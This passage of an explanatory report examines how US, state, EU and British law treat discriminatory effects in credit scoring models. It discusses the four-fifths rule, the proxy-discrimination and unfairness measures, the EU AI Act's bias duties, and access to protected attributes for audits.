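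American agencies usually compare rates instead of variances. Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from employment law, they generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The rule has gradually spread to finance, according to Chhun and colleagues.

The ratio depends heavily on where a lender sets its cut-off. If the invented lender approves everyone with an above-average score, it approves 69 percent of the older half of applicants and 31 percent of the younger half, a ratio of 0.45, which fails badly. If it lowers the cut-off until it approves 95 percent of all applicants, the rates become 99 and 91 percent. The ratio rises to 0.92, which passes comfortably, although the lender refuses younger applicants about eleven times as often as older ones. Moving the cut-off doesn't change the scores, UF or PD.

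PD does not fit neatly into the three stages. Proxy reliance makes a lender's predictions more accurate, so the lender can present it as part of the business justification. The plaintiff could propose the discrimination-free score as an alternative, but that score barely lowers UF, so a judge may not consider it much less discriminatory. A disparate-impact case is therefore a poor way to challenge proxy reliance itself. A rule against proxies suits PD better, but the federal rule now requires intent.

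### State law

NCLC argues that the CFPB's reading of the federal Act should have little influence on how state courts interpret their states' own credit discrimination laws. It counts California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be unlawful there, and Maryland wrote protection against discriminatory effects into its housing law in May 2026.

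The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This objection has some force against a lender that adjusts its cut-offs until approval rates match. It is weaker against the discrimination-free score, because two people with the same inputs get the same score whatever their race. But the lender needs data on race to fit that score, and a court hostile to any use of race might object even to that.

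Every state also has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Gillis and colleagues suggest that these laws could supplement discrimination law, although seven states exempt most lenders. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A borrower can hardly avoid a proxy that they don't know about, so the argument would depend on the size of the injury and on the benefits. An auditor can estimate the injury, such as the $30 a year that a low-income borrower overpaid in the earlier example, but nobody has settled whether that amount counts as substantial.

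### The European Union and Britain

European law distinguishes direct discrimination, which is based on the protected characteristic itself, from indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification, whether or not the disadvantage is intended. UF is relevant to the disadvantage and PD to the justification, because PD shows how much of a score the lender's permitted inputs can't justify by themselves.

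The European Commission came close to this distinction after the EU's highest court banned insurers from pricing by gender in 2011. In the Commission's examples, which Chhun and colleagues recount, a car insurer may use engine size because it is related to risk, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. The insurer may not use a driver's height, which predicts claims only because men are taller. Height has only a proxy effect, while engine size has a direct effect and may also have a proxy effect. The Commission's all-or-nothing rule would let the insurer keep both effects of engine size, so an audit based on PD would be stricter.

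The EU's AI Act classes two financial uses of AI as high-risk: assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for fraud detection, and assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance. Article 10 will require providers of these systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Chhun and colleagues argue that this duty must also cover a system's outputs, since the data can do harm only through them. The Act does not specify a measure of bias or a threshold that systems must meet.

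The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its original text applied the high-risk duties to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest, so the 2026 date in older guides is no longer reliable. The technical standards meant to spell out the duties are behind schedule, and because they will apply to every industry, they are unlikely to settle questions specific to lending.

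Chhun and colleagues distinguish disparity from bias and discrimination, which people often confuse with it. A bias is a disparity that departs from a stated standard, and discrimination is a bias that the law or a firm's own policy makes unacceptable. UF measures disparity, while PD measures bias, using the discrimination-free predictions as the standard. Neither measure can establish whether a PD of 0.051 amounts to discrimination, because that is a legal judgement.

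They also point out that European rules place conflicting demands on lenders. Consumer credit law is meant to protect people from loans they can't repay, so it treats wrong approvals as the main danger, while the AI Act focuses more on wrong refusals. If the lender in population B switched to the discrimination-free score, it would approve some applicants it now refuses. Because that score predicts repayment slightly less well, a consumer regulator could object to some of the approvals an equality regulator had asked for.

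In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination that has no objective justification. It sets no statistical threshold, so judges and regulators weigh the evidence case by case. The Financial Conduct Authority also looks at whether a firm can identify, measure and correct bias throughout a model's life, which links discrimination law and model governance more closely than in the United States.

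European auditors can obtain some protected attributes more easily than others. Age and sex are ordinary personal data under EU privacy law, so a lender that already holds them can use them in an audit fairly freely. Ethnic origin and health are sensitive data, which firms may process only in narrow circumstances. The AI Act adds an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. But a lender that has never asked customers their ethnicity would still have to collect or estimate it.
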